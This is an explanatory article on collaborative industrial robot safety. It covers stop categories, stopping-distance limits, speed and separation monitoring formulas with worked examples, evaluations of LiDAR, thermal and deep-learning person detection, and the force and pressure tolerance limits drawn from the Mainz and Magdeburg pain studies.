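After a category 2 stop the motors still have power, so a fault could set the arm moving again. During monitored standstill, the safety controller cuts the power if the arm moves. DGUV accepts category 2 for a protective stop only with this monitoring. The robot can return to work faster after a category 2 stop because the drives are still on. OSHA adds that this type of stop causes less wear on the electrical switching parts.

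A restart interlock keeps the robot stopped after the light curtain clears until someone deliberately resets it. According to Universal Robots, the 2011 edition did not explicitly require this function, and the 2025 edition requires a safety-rated version. This requirement does not rule out every automatic restart. The company's current arms can resume automatically after a protective stop if the integrator configures them to, and OSHA accepts automatic resumption where the system can confirm that nobody remains in the space.

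An accident in OSHA's technical manual shows how a motionless arm can mislead people. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector let the sensor send the signal the program needed to continue, and the arm struck the worker. The arm had probably paused between instructions rather than entered a protective stop. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding among the possible causes. The arm would have stayed still if a safeguard had detected the worker entering and an interlock had held the stop until someone reset it.

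### Why stopping limits act in advance

A stop takes time. The control system first has to react, and the arm then has to brake. DGUV treats the reaction time as almost constant, while the braking distance depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is stretched out. If the deceleration is steady, then:

stopping distance ≈ speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, both invented for illustration, an arm moving at one metre per second would need 200 millimetres to stop. It would travel 100 millimetres before it starts to brake and another 100 while braking.

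Suppose the integrator sets a stopping-distance limit of 100 millimetres. Once the arm is braking at full strength, nothing can shorten the distance it still has to travel, so the safety controller has to limit the arm's speed before braking begins. With these numbers, the arm can stop within 100 millimetres only if it is moving at no more than about 620 millimetres per second.

The permitted speed changes as the arm works. If a heavier workpiece halves the deceleration, the arm may move at only 500 millimetres per second. The safety controller keeps checking whether the arm could stop within the limit and slows it when necessary. The stopping-time limit works the same way. Universal Robots gives the example of a 300-millisecond limit, which would allow one metre per second under the original assumptions.

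This gives the integrator one figure for the whole job instead of a different stopping distance for every pose and load. The 40-millimetre tolerance still applies, so a cautious integrator would allow 140 millimetres for a 100-millimetre limit.

Without these functions, the integrator has to rely on measurements. The 2011 edition required manufacturers to publish stopping times and distances, including values at 33%, 66% and 100% of load, speed and extension for category 1 stops. The integrator then had to confirm them on the real system. Hartmann and colleagues found that the measurement rules in the 2025 edition apply only to robots that lack the two limiting functions. Universal Robots concludes that users of these functions don't need to verify stopping performance periodically, but OSHA's general advice to employers is to keep checking it. Continued checking seems safer wherever a cell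 relies on category 0 stops, because worn, hot or dirty brakes take longer to halt the arm.

### Reduced settings

Many of the limits have two values, normal and reduced, so that the arm doesn't have to work slowly all day because a worker might come near it for a few minutes. At the bench, the normal speed limit could be 1,000 millimetres per second and the reduced limit 200. The same safety functions run with either set of values, and Universal Robots stresses that "reduced" is neither a mode nor a safety function in its own right.

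The arm's position can trigger the change to reduced settings. The integrator defines a plane, and the reduced settings apply when the tool centre point is beyond it. The arm starts the change over 2 centimetres from the plane and completes it within 2 centimetres of the plane. This suits a bench where the worker always stands on the same side.

An outside device, such as a scanner that detects someone approaching, can also trigger the reduced settings through a safety input, and they take effect within 500 milliseconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1 metre per second could travel 0.5 metres, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed DGUV uses for safeguards, would cover 0.8 metres. The scanner has to detect people early enough to allow for both distances. The input triggers the reduced settings when its signal goes low, so a broken wire should slow the arm.

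### Manual mode and the enabling device

Technicians often program a robot from inside the safeguards while it has power. In manual mode, they move the arm with a teach pendant, a portable control unit, normally at no more than 250 millimetres per second. OSHA (1987) cited an American standard that already recommended a maximum of 10 inches (about 250 millimetres) per second for teaching a robot.

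This speed is meant to let a person get out of the way. If someone takes half a second to react, the tool moves 125 millimetres in that time. DGUV considers bumping the only hazard in most cases, but wants a lower speed where the arm could crush or shear something, for example when the technician positions a part in a fixture.

The guidance differs on where to measure the speed. DGUV refers to the speed at the tool holder, whereas OSHA recommends at most 250 millimetres per second on any part of the application. OSHA's limit is stricter for a long tool, whose tip can move faster than its holder.

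For tests that need the arm's full working speed, the 2011 edition provides a separate manual high-speed mode, in which the technician needs a protected position with at least half a metre of clearance. The high speed ends if more than five minutes pass without anyone pressing the enabling device. On Universal Robots' arms, the technician can raise the speed with a slider on the pendant, but the speed returns to 250 millimetres per second whenever someone activates the enabling device again.

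The enabling device is a three-position switch that the technician must hold in its middle position for the arm to move. The arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes the switch fully. A startled person may do either. Older switches had only two positions, so a hand that clenched in panic kept the robot enabled. When a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes back through its middle position, and the design must ensure that this does not re-enable the arm.

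Pressing the enabling device must not start a movement by itself; a separate button must do that. DGUV warns that this button does not have to meet the requirements for safety functions, so a fault in it could make the arm move as soon as someone presses the enabling device. DGUV asks employers to cover this possibility in training. Any other people who have to be inside the safeguards need their own protection, such as additional enabling devices.

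DGUV recommends that the enabling device trigger a category 0 stop, or a category 1 stop with monitored braking. Universal Robots uses a category 2 stop, which keeps the drives on. The difference matters less if the standstill monitoring is reliable, because the arm would lose power as soon as it moved.

Under the 2011 edition, arms with force limits did not need an enabling device. According to Universal Robots, the new edition requires a three-position device on every robot and a strict separation between manual and automatic operation. It also requires a safety function called single point of control, which lets only one source command the robot at a time. While a technician controls the robot through the pendant, other software cannot start a movement.

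### What the limits miss

The speed and force limits apply at the elbow, at the flange and at no more than two tool points that the integrator defines. If the only tool point defined is the tool centre point, and it lies on the axis of the last joint, the safety controller calculates a tool speed of zero when only that joint turns. But if the far corner of the bracket is 300 millimetres from the axis and the joint turns at 90 degrees per second, the corner moves at about 470 millimetres per second, nearly twice the limit set in the risk assessment.

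The integrator can define the second tool point at the corner of the bracket, so the speed limit applies there too. Alternatively, the integrator can limit the speed of the last joint. A corner 300 millimetres from the axis reaches 250 millimetres per second when the joint turns at about 47.7 degrees per second. Subtracting the tolerance of 1.15 and rounding down gives a setting of 46 degrees per second. The joint limit works only while the other joints are still, since their motion adds to the speed of the corner. Both solutions need new settings if the bracket is replaced with a longer one.

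Each tool point can have a radius, which makes it a sphere large enough to enclose the gripper and the part. The arm stops before any of the sphere crosses a safety plane, but the safety controller limits speed only at the sphere's centre.

The safety system does not monitor the tool's own action, but the integrator can connect the arm's safety-rated stop output to the tool's power supply, so the tool stops when the arm does. This does not suit every tool. On Universal Robots' arms, an emergency stop already removes power from the tool connection, and a gripper that needs power to hold its load could then drop it.

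The rear of the arm can also be dangerous. OSHA describes a case in which a worker entered a cell during automatic operation and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post. OSHA lists inadequate guarding and the position of the post as possible causes. A joint position limit could have kept the back of the arm away from the post if the integrator had considered what stood behind the robot, but a safety plane that applies only to the tool would not have.

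## Keeping a protective distance from people

The limits described so far apply to the arm's own motion, but speed and separation monitoring (SSM) also accounts for where people are. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the control system compares it with the protective separation distance, the smallest distance that SSM permits at that moment. If the person is closer, the robot slows or stops. Slowing may be enough, because a slower robot needs less distance. Once the person has moved away, the robot can speed up again.

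If the calculated distance is too short, the arm may still be moving when the person reaches it, but an overly long distance reduces working time because the robot slows or stops for people who were never in danger.

### Deriving the formula

The calculation goes back to ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safeguards around machinery. Suppose a press has a light curtain in front of it. When someone walks through the curtain, the press has to come to rest before that person can touch it, so the curtain must stand at least as far away as a person can walk in the time the press takes to stop. Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), an article from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the basic formula in the 2024 edition:

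S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. D_DS is an allowance for reaching past the sensor, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The standard sets K at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 metres per second for a moving hand or arm. If the calculation with 2.0 gives a distance of more than half a metre, designers may use 1.6 instead, but the resulting distance must be at least half a metre.

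A press stays where it is, whereas a robot arm can travel towards the person while it is stopping. The 2016 specification on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, therefore added the robot's movement:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains how to calculate each term. T_r is the time the system needs to react, T_s is the time the arm then needs to stop, and v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot.

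- **S_h** is the person's travel. The person keeps walking while the system reacts and while the arm brakes, so S_h = v_h × (T_r + T_s).
- **S_r** is the robot's travel before it starts to brake: S_r = v_r × T_r.
- **S_s** is the robot's braking distance. If the arm slows evenly, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so S_s = v_r × T_s ÷ 2.
- **C** is the reach allowance, the distance a part of the body can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
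- **Z_d** is the uncertainty in the person's position, and **Z_r** is the uncertainty in the robot's.

The first three terms are simplified forms of integrals. The exact version of the first is S_h = ∫ v_h(t) dt, taken from the present until the arm stops. It depends on how fast the person will walk during the next fraction of a second, which no sensor can measure in advance. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification uses the same assumed speed as ISO 13855, 1.6 or 2.0 metres per second.

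The reach allowance depends on the sensor's resolution. For light curtains, Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, quote a rule from ISO 13855: C = 8 × (d − 14), where C is the allowance and d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, both in millimetres. A curtain that detects a 30-millimetre object needs an allowance of 128 millimetres. A coarser sensor may miss an outstretched arm, so it needs an allowance of about an arm's length.

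The formula is now in a normative (binding) annex, which Hartmann and colleagues identify as Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), a draft on which voting opened in December 2020, already listed this annex as normative. The 2025 edition also requires the integrator to state in the handbook how many people an SSM application allows for and what its stopping distances are.

### A worked example

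Suppose the arm at the bench is moving at 1.0 metre per second when the worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The reach allowance is 0.85 metres, and the two uncertainties total 0.1 metres. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for an arm moving at half the speed, which stops in half the time.

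| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.48 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Braking distance, S_s | 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.20 m | 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.05 m |
| Reach allowance, C | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Uncertainties, Z_d + Z_r | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance, S** | **2.05 m** | **1.53 m** |

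The person's travel and the reach allowance make up 1.65 metres, or 80%, of the 2.05-metre protective distance. The arm's movement accounts for only 0.30 metres. Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by 0.52 metres, and most of that reduction (0.32 metres) comes from the person having less time to walk.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 accounts for a moving hazard with a single extra term, S_M. For a machine that decelerates at a constant rate, S_M = v₀ × T − (d ÷ 2) × t_m², where v₀ is the initial speed, d is now the deceleration and t_m is the braking time. The arm decelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared, so S_M is 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.4² = 0.30 metres, which equals the sum of S_r and S_s in the table. The standard adds a further distance for a machine that may still be accelerating when the sensor detects someone.

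Even if the arm moved so slowly that it could stop almost instantly, the protective distance would still be 1.11 metres. That is the sum of 0.16 metres for the person's travel during the reaction time, the reach allowance and the uncertainties. With these values, the arm could never hand a bracket to the worker under SSM alone. It would have to stand still or switch to a speed and force at which contact is tolerable.

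Every additional 0.1 seconds of reaction time also adds 0.26 metres to the protective distance at the higher speed, because the person and the robot are still moving towards each other.

### NIST's work on the method

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped write the SSM part of the 2016 specification and tested the method while the committee was still working. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a prototype that used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people and anything else that moved. The system used these measurements and the robot's reported position and velocity to calculate the required distance, then commanded the robot to stop or restart.

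After the formula was settled, Marvel and Norcross, two members of the same group, discussed it and its inputs in detail, tested it, and gave guidance on using it where people work (*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, 2016). In their account, sensing systems outside the robot do the monitoring.

The less often such a system updates its measurements, the more distance it needs. A system that measures positions five times a second may start processing data that are already 0.2 seconds old. At the speeds in the worked example, the gap can shrink by 0.52 metres in that time. With old data, the system could trigger a stop after the robot has passed the person, when it is either too late to prevent a dangerously close pass or unnecessary.

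Some robot controllers now report their joint positions every 5 to 8 milliseconds. In the newer experimental systems described below, most of the delay comes from finding the person.

### Laser scanners and fixed zones

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane, usually near the floor, and measures how long the reflections take to return. The integrator draws zones on this plane. *A Hybrid Architecture for Safe Human–Robot Industrial Tasks* (Lettera, Costa and Callegari, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot slows to a preset speed when a person enters a warning zone and stops when the person enters a danger zone inside it.

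The scanner only has to detect that something has entered a zone, not identify it. This makes it easier to rate, and scanners such as the SICK model in the earlier PFH calculation reach Performance Level d. But a fixed zone doesn't move with the arm, so the integrator has to assume that the arm is always at the point of its restricted space nearest to the person.

At the bench, the safety planes keep the arm within 0.8 metres of its base. If the arm slows to 0.5 metres per second in the warning zone, the danger zone has to extend 0.8 + 1.53 = 2.33 metres from the base. The reduced settings can take half a second to apply. The worker could walk 0.8 metres in that time, and the arm might still be at full speed at the end of it, so the warning zone has to extend 0.8 + 2.05 + 0.8 = 3.65 metres from the base.

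Zones of this size often extend into walkways. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe workshops in which the monitored area overlaps routes used by other workers and by automated vehicles that deliver parts. The scanner treats a passing vehicle like a person, so the robot slows down for it.

Sensors on the arm would move with it, but they need enough range to detect a person in time. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a commercial robot skin that senses objects electrically at a distance of two to five centimetres. A walking person would cover 16 centimetres during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, more than the skin's range.

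### A three-dimensional scanner

LiDAR also measures distances with laser light, and a three-dimensional LiDAR scanner measures in many directions instead of a single plane. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that combines a FANUC robot that can lift 25 kilograms with a prototype scanner its maker had developed for railways.

The system repeats these steps about five times a second. It first sorts the scanner's measurements into a grid of 10-centimetre cubes. It then removes the cubes that the arm occupies, which it works out from the robot controller's joint angles, and those that contained fixed objects when the cell was empty. If a large enough cluster of cubes remains, the system treats it as an intruder and draws an upright cylinder around it. It then calculates the protective separation distance for the robot at standstill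 and at 50%, 80% and 100% of its programmed speed, and selects the fastest of these speeds for which the intruder is far enough away.

This method treats anything that is neither robot nor known background as an intruder, so it doesn't have to recognise people. The system can also predict movement by extrapolating the person's path from the last few scans and looking up the arm's next positions in a recording of the task program. The arm prediction is accurate only while the recording matches the program, so it could be wrong after a technician edits the program.

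Podgorelec and colleagues published measurements from 12 tests, all with the arm moving at only 0.2 metres per second. In each test, the arm had to stop more than 20 centimetres from the person. It did so in all five tests where a person walked slowly towards it and in two of the three where a person stood in its path. The third missed the requirement by a millimetre. When the person reached towards the arm, it met the requirement in only two of four tests. In one failure the system did not detect the person's hands, and in the other it detected them too late. When a person approached at 1.6 metres per second, the system passed 6 of 10 trials.

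The 20-centimetre requirement is lenient because it includes a reach allowance of only 10 centimetres, compared with 85 in the worked example. The other 10 centimetres are for uncertainty. A larger allowance would have made the arm stop earlier, so the arm might also have passed a stricter test. But a 10-centimetre allowance leaves almost no margin for a hand that the scanner fails to detect.

The scanner's resolution helps explain why it missed hands. At its highest scanning speed, it spreads 47 lines over 40 degrees, so the lines are more than 6 centimetres apart beyond about four metres. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), the protocol used for these trials, says the lines should be no more than 5 to 6 centimetres apart to detect an arm. The organisations that built the LiDAR system also developed this protocol, so the trials were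 not an independent check.

The scanner is also slow to react. In COVR's example, the person moves at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1.0, the same speeds as at the bench, and the reach allowance is 0.3 metres. The scanner and its computer take 0.4 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.512 seconds to stop. The required distance is 2.515 metres, nearly half a metre more than at the bench.

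Podgorelec and colleagues conclude that the system operates safely within limited speed ranges. Their results support this for a person who walks slowly towards a slow arm in full view, but not for hands or for normal walking speed. They acknowledge that a faster and finer scanner would help, and that a second scanner, or one mounted overhead, could cover areas hidden behind objects. The system also treats two people standing close together as one intruder, and someone could step out from behind another person without warning.

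### Telling people from machines

If a system could distinguish a delivery vehicle from a worker, the robot would not have to slow down for the vehicle as it does for a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose multiplying S_h, the distance the person travels, by 1 for a human and 0 for a machine. In their example, the robot moves at 2.5 metres per second, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the required distance is 2.92 metres. Removing the person's travel cuts this distance by 55%, to about 1.32 metres.

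This reduction was calculated rather than measured on a working robot. The example also leaves out the reach allowance and the uncertainties. If these added up to 0.95 metres, as at the bench, the reduction would be about 41%.

Their experiment tested whether a cheap thermal camera could make the distinction. The program registered a person whenever the highest temperature in the picture exceeded 24 °C. The researchers tried two cameras, each with only 32 by 32 pixels, on one person standing between half a metre and four metres away in a room at about 22 °C. At every distance, the camera with a 33-degree view measured a temperature more than 5 °C higher when the person was present. The one with a 90-degree view could not distinguish the person from the empty room beyond two metres, because each pixel then covered more than the exposed skin.

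The program may mistake a vehicle with a hot motor for a person, but this only slows the robot down, as Himmelsbach and colleagues point out. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The program classifies an object as a machine whenever it detects nothing warm, so a worker who is too far away for the wide-angle camera, or whose skin is covered, would get the shorter distance meant for vehicles. A safer design would treat every object as a person unless it had positive evidence of a vehicle, such as a position signal from the vehicle itself.

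Himmelsbach and colleagues also suggest a variant in which the factor is the probability that the object is human. This would be unsafe. If the system were 90% sure that an object was a vehicle, it would keep only a tenth of S_h, so a person mistaken for a vehicle would get only a tenth of the walking distance they need.

### Cameras and deep learning

A neural network trained on labelled pictures can find people and individual body parts in a camera image. Bricher and Müller, of Johannes Kepler University in Linz, tested whether such a network could speed up a task in which a KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A depth camera recorded the colour of each point in the scene and its distance from the camera.

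When the person came too close, the arm slowed to a speed that the researchers had measured as tolerable on contact, instead of stopping. They compared four ways of finding the person:

| Method | What the network finds | Longest measured delay | Person's travel in that time | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | A box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation | The person's outline | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
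| Pose estimation | The positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part segmentation | The outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |

The same job took 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner and 35.1 seconds with no sensor, because the arm then always moved at the lowest permitted speed. The best learned method took about 15% less time than the scanner.

Body-part segmentation was the slowest method but among the most accurate, with an estimated position error of up to 15 centimetres. The two methods that treated the body as a whole had errors of 40 to 77 centimetres in their worst direction, partly because the researchers compared the results with a limited number of markers on the body. The system failed to detect people in certain poses.

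The time saving may also be larger than a compliant system could achieve. Bricher and Müller leave out the braking distance, S_s, because their arm slows down instead of stopping. For the robot's travel before braking, they count only the 3 milliseconds needed to read the joint angles, which comes to 5 millimetres. But the arm also keeps moving while the computer processes the image, and at its top speed of 1.6 metres per second it would cover 0.16 metres every tenth of a second. Adding this travel would lengthen the required distance, so the arm would have to slow down earlier and more often.

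Bricher and Müller present the work as a feasibility study and say that the system is neither certified nor ready for use. They tested one person on one task, with ten repetitions of each method.

### Why learned perception is hard to rate

A safety function for SSM covers everything from the sensor to the stop, so the part that detects people needs a safety rating too. In Bricher and Müller's set-up, the command to slow down reaches the robot through a safety-rated controller. That controller doesn't make the whole chain safety-rated, because it can act only on the network's detections, and the lowest-rated part limits the rating of the chain.

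A scanner's PFH reflects how often its parts fail, but a network can miss a crouching worker without any part failing. It will probably miss the worker again in a similar image. A second channel running the same network would make the same mistake, so comparing the two channels would not reveal it. Two different networks might give different results more often, but they could still fail together if crouching people were rare in both sets of training images.

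Testing could in principle replace a calculation based on part failures, but it would take a very long time. Performance Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a system would have to run for about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one camera more than 340 years, or a thousand cameras about four months of continuous running. By comparison, each measurement in Bricher and Müller's accuracy tests lasted three minutes. The result would also apply only to the kinds of people, clothing, lighting and clutter that the cameras had encountered, and it might no longer hold if the network were retrained.

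The system also has to detect its own failures. A network gives the same output when the area is empty as when it has missed someone. Bricher and Müller counted missed detections as a first step towards estimating diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a system detects. They knew that a person was in front of the camera, but a system in a factory doesn't have that information and would need a check such as a second sensor that works on a different principle. Bricher and Müller suggest using several cameras that check one another.

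Timing raises a similar difficulty. The functional safety standards ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 require designers to use the longest possible reaction time, including the effects of hardware faults and communication delays. Bricher and Müller measured each method for 300 seconds and used the longest delay they saw. On a computer that also runs other software, a longer delay could occur later.

Learned perception is easier to justify when safety doesn't depend on it. An integrator could use a safety-rated scanner to stop the robot and a camera only to slow it down earlier. If the camera missed someone, the scanner would still stop the arm. The network needs a safety rating when its output lets the robot move faster or closer to people than it could with the scanner alone, which is also how Bricher and Müller's system saves time.

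### Do worst-case assumptions stop robots needlessly?

Like most of these researchers, Lettera and colleagues argue that standard SSM systems use a constant distance based on the worst case, so robots slow down for people who are standing still or walking away. They instead measure how fast each person is moving. Twelve infrared cameras track reflective markers on the workers' gloves, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts each worker's next position and velocity. The robot can then adjust its speed continuously instead of switching between a few preset values.

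If the worker at the bench were moving at 0.4 metres per second, this method would reduce the allowance for their travel from 0.80 to 0.20 metres and the total protective distance from 2.05 to 1.45 metres. However, people can change speed. If the worker sped up to 1.6 metres per second just after the measurement, then before the arm stopped they could cover up to 0.6 metres more than the system had allowed for. That would use up most of the allowance for an outstretched arm. The system also can't track a visitor who isn't wearing the gloves.

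Under the COVR protocol, by contrast, designers must estimate uncertain values so that the distance gets longer, and may give up efficiency for safety but never the reverse. According to the protocol, prediction should make the robot's movements smoother, and the system should already be safe without it. The LiDAR trials did not fully meet this standard. In one test the arm stopped 20.1 centimetres from the person, where the required minimum was 20, and Podgorelec and colleagues credit the prediction with preventing a violation.

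People may move faster than the standard's "worst case" walking speed. Himmelsbach and colleagues use 2.5 metres per second as a maximum for people. At that speed, the worker at the bench would cover 1.25 metres before the arm stopped, 0.45 metres more than the formula allows. Podgorelec and colleagues warn that their system cannot guarantee safety above 1.6 metres per second. A designer who replaces the standard value with a lower measured one reduces an already limited safety margin.

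Still, the complaint is justified where the robot reacts to vehicles, or where a fixed zone assumes that the arm is always at its outer limit. In Bricher and Müller's experiment, the conventional scanner cut the cycle from 35.1 to 27.0 seconds, about two-thirds of the reduction achieved by the best learned method, which cut it to 22.8. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite another study, of a sorting task, in which zones that varied with the speeds of the robot and the person shortened the work by 10%.

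Integrators can also shorten the distance without making more favourable assumptions about how people behave. If the arm at the bench could stop from full speed in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4, perhaps with a lighter tool, the distance would fall from 2.05 to 1.63 metres. Even with the slower stop, a fine light curtain with a reach allowance of 0.128 metres would reduce it to about 1.33 metres. This reduction is larger than the one from measuring the worker's speed in the example above, and it doesn't depend on the worker continuing to walk slowly. A planner that steers the arm away from people can avoid some of the remaining stops, but it doesn't change the protective separation distance.

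## How much contact the human body tolerates

Before a robot arm can hand brackets to a worker under power and force limiting (PFL), the integrator has to know how hard it may press on a hand or bump into a chest. The usual reference for these limits is the table in ISO/TS 15066, which groups 29 points on the body into 12 regions. DGUV published the same values in its 2017 guidance.

### Why both force and pressure have limits

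Pressure is force divided by area. If the flat face of a bracket pushes against a worker's hand with 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four kilograms, the worker may hardly mind, but the same force through a corner can hurt. A pressure limit accounts for edges and corners, but a broad, padded surface can push very hard without producing high pressure anywhere. DGUV therefore also limits force, so that a soft contact doesn't overload deeper tissue or knock someone over, and a contact fails if it exceeds either limit.

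Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report from the Fraunhofer IFF research institute and the university's trauma surgery clinic in Magdeburg, show how the two limits fit together. If p is the pressure limit, F the force limit and A the contact area, the permitted force is:

- p × A, for areas up to F ÷ p
- F, for all larger areas

For the back of the non-dominant hand, the limits are 190 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) for pressure and 140 newtons for force. At a contact area of 0.74 cm² (140 ÷ 190), which is smaller than most fingernails, a force of 140 newtons reaches both limits. On smaller areas the pressure limit applies first, so a corner that touches only 0.2 cm² may press with no more than 38 newtons. This assumes even pressure. A real edge concentrates the pressure, which lowers the permitted force, and the exact contact area is rarely known, so the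 integrator has to check both limits.

Behrens and Pliske attribute the pattern to how nerves transmit pain. Signals from many nerve endings converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum is large enough. A few strong signals from under a sharp edge can reach that threshold, and so can many weak ones from a large area.

### Clamping and impact

Quasi-static contact, or clamping, traps a body part, such as a hand caught between the bracket and a steel post. Transient contact, or impact, is a brief blow from which the body part can recoil, such as a bump against the forearm in free space. People can bear a higher force if it lasts only a moment, so the table's force and pressure limits are twice as high for impact as for clamping. When clamping begins with a short peak in force, DGUV applies the impact limit to the peak and the clamping limit to the force that remains.

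| Body region | Clamping force | Impact force | Sample clamping pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No multiplier | 110 N/cm² (jaw muscle) |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No multiplier | 130 N/cm² (middle of the forehead) |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² (breastbone) |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² (abdominal muscle) |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 N/cm² (back of the non-dominant hand), 300 N/cm² (pad of the dominant forefinger) |
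| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 250 N/cm² (thigh muscle) |

### Where the numbers come from

The pressures come from an experiment that DGUV commissioned at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how researchers pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people, three times at each point. The device, an algometer, steadily increased the load until the person pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful.

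People differ widely in when they begin to feel pain, so the committee had to choose one value from each set of 100 thresholds. It chose the third quartile, the value that three-quarters of the thresholds do not exceed. At this "pain-onset limit", about three-quarters of the people tested had already begun to feel pain.

The force values come from a different source, a review of 180 publications by DGUV's research institute. The institute looked for the force at which very slight injuries begin, meaning injuries less serious than grade 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the lowest grade doctors use to classify injuries. DGUV considers the values conservative based on previous experience, but it was already preparing further research when it published them.

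The table therefore mixes two criteria. Many people begin to feel pain at the pressure limits, whereas the force limits are close to the level at which slight injury might begin, and contact at that force could hurt a good deal.

The factor of two for impacts rests on the least evidence. DGUV derives it from a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance and from Mewes and Mauser's *Safeguarding Crushing Points by Limitation of Forces* (2003). According to DGUV, these sources support a factor of at least two and usually more, so it chose two to be cautious.

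### The Magdeburg experiments

Between 2015 and 2019, Behrens and Pliske's team tested 112 people at 28 of the 29 points to replace the estimates with measurements. They collected about 29,000 results.

The clamping tests used the same type of algometer as in Mainz. The subject held a three-position switch, much like the enabling device on a teach pendant. The middle position let an operator turn a crank that pushed a rod against the subject's body. When pain began, the subject pushed the switch to its last position and the rod sprang back.

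For impacts, the team built a pendulum that could strike at up to 1.25 metres per second, with a mass of about 6 or 16 kilograms. They released it from increasing heights until the subject said "stop". The pain threshold lay between the last two blows, so they recorded the midpoint. If a blow of 150 newtons was painless and the next, at 160, hurt, they recorded 155. Subjects wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, because people who see a blow coming tense their muscles.

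Each device had one of two contact shapes. An aluminium block, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, represented a semi-sharp part such as a tool edge, and a foam-covered disc 30 millimetres across represented a blunt one. The pressure limits came from the block and the force limits came from the disc.

The results confirmed that, at every point tested, people tolerate more force in a short contact than in a long one, and more through a large area than through a small one. The dominant hand tolerated more force than the other, but this is of little use to integrators because they can't know which hand a robot will hit. The team at first required at least 30% of the subjects to be manual workers, but dropped the rule after finding no significant difference between manual workers' pain thresholds and other people's.

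Sex made a difference at many places on the body. When the Magdeburg team later modelled the data, the third quartile for blunt clamping on the breastbone was roughly 50 newtons for women and just under 100 for men. They found no clear difference on the forefinger. For a workforce that is 70% male, the model gives a breastbone limit of about 80 newtons, well above the women's value. The older table does not distinguish between the sexes. Body weight may also matter. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites research in which obese people had significantly lower pain thresholds.

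Behrens and Pliske used the third quartile again, so their limits are directly comparable with the Mainz pressures. In the table below, the older value comes first in each pair:

| Point on the body | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 → 50 | none → 70 | 110 → 30 |
| Breastbone | 140 → 90 | 280 → 110 | 120 → 70 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 → 60 | 220 → 80 | 140 → 40 |
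| Upper arm bone | 150 → 70 | 300 → 160 | 220 → 60 |
| Palm, non-dominant | 140 → 160 | 280 → 360 | 260 → 70 |
| Back of the hand, non-dominant | 140 → 140 | 280 → 250 | 190 → 180 |
| Shin | 130 → 150 | 260 → 270 | 220 → 210 |

If the aim is to avoid pain, the older force limits are suitable for the hand and shin but much too high for the trunk and upper arm, as one would expect of values derived from injury data. Doubling the clamping limit to set the impact limit also works well for the hand, where the measured ratio of impact to clamping force was 2 or more at eight of the nine points. Elsewhere, doubling allows too much force, because the ratio was below 2 at 16 of the 19 points tested.

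### The disagreement over pressure

The largest differences are in the clamping pressures, even though both teams used the same kind of algometer and plunger. Behrens and Pliske's control group in Magdeburg felt pain at far lower pressures than the Mainz subjects, especially where soft tissue covers the bone. The results were much closer when Behrens and Pliske compared the two groups by force. The discrepancy more likely comes from how the teams measured or analysed pressure than from greater sensitivity in the Magdeburg subjects, which should have affected both measures by a similar amount. The pressure-sensing foil in Magdeburg did not cover the whole plunger, so the researchers had to estimate the missing values.

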